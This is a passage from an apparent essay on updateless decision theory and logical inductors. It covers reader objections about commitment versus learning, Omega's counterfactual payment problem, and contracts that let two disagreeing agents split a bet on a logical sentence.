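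Another reader argued that updateless agents should do at least as well as agents that always use their latest beliefs, because an updateless agent can adopt the policy of always using its latest beliefs if that policy looks best. It can also adopt policies that the other agents can't, such as paying Omega. The reader suggested searching for good policies with a market in which some traders would propose the policies that ordinary learning would produce.

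Soto accepted that an updateless agent can adopt a policy of using its latest beliefs, but pointed out that it can't later change its mind about which such policy is best. "At least as well" therefore means at least as well as judged by the prior. With B at the top and no trader trading on sentences about later prices, the agent values paying at $32 and waiting at $0. It therefore estimates that it does better than an agent that waits, and nothing that happens later can change that estimate.

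The same reader mentioned agents whose priors are so perverse that every observation takes their beliefs further from the truth. Logical inductors don't have this problem with provable sentences, because the price of every theorem approaches 1 whatever the order of the traders. But the agent can still be stuck with a bad policy if that policy doesn't use the market's later prices, however good they are.

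Soto doubts that open-minded updatelessness escapes the trade-off between learning and commitment. One of its defenders replied that if we know of a specific way staying open-minded could be harmful, the method can recommend committing. The defender added that if we know of none, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open-minded does more harm than good. This is a reasonable default for a person, but LIA's early prices needn't follow it, because a top trader can move them to predict harm without any specific reason.

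A third reader proposed giving up on the problem by letting the agent use the results of all its computations and be updateless only about what it observes. The agent would then always act on its latest prices, so early prices would have no influence. It would refuse Omega's request whenever it knew the digit, a loss the reader was willing to accept. Agents could still make useful commitments by other means. Soto answered that they would have to choose those commitments before thinking much, so they might choose badly. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* also describes updatelessness as more convincing for observations than for mathematics, but expresses discomfort with treating the two so differently. It suggests that an agent might instead learn from experience to handle problems like Omega's.

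### Waiting together

A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026), an essay about trade between parties that can't interact directly, makes a related point about groups of agents. Choosing a policy early helps an agent coordinate with its other possible selves, but not with strangers. To coordinate with strangers, the comment suggests that agents agree to follow a shared computation, which it calls a contract. They choose the contract for its general aims, before they know which actions it will require.

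This could help the two agents that lost $100 because each demanded $60. They could agree by the deadline to wait until the deductive process settles φ, then give all the money to the first agent if φ is true and to the second if it is false. Because they disagree about φ, each agent thinks it has a 60% chance of getting the money, so it values the contract at the $60 it had demanded and is willing to sign.

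The contract works only if each agent's day-2 market has sensible prices for what will happen if the agent signs. The axioms must also prove or disprove φ. If φ were "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and the deductive process published only theorems of Peano arithmetic, the agents would wait forever for a proof or disproof.
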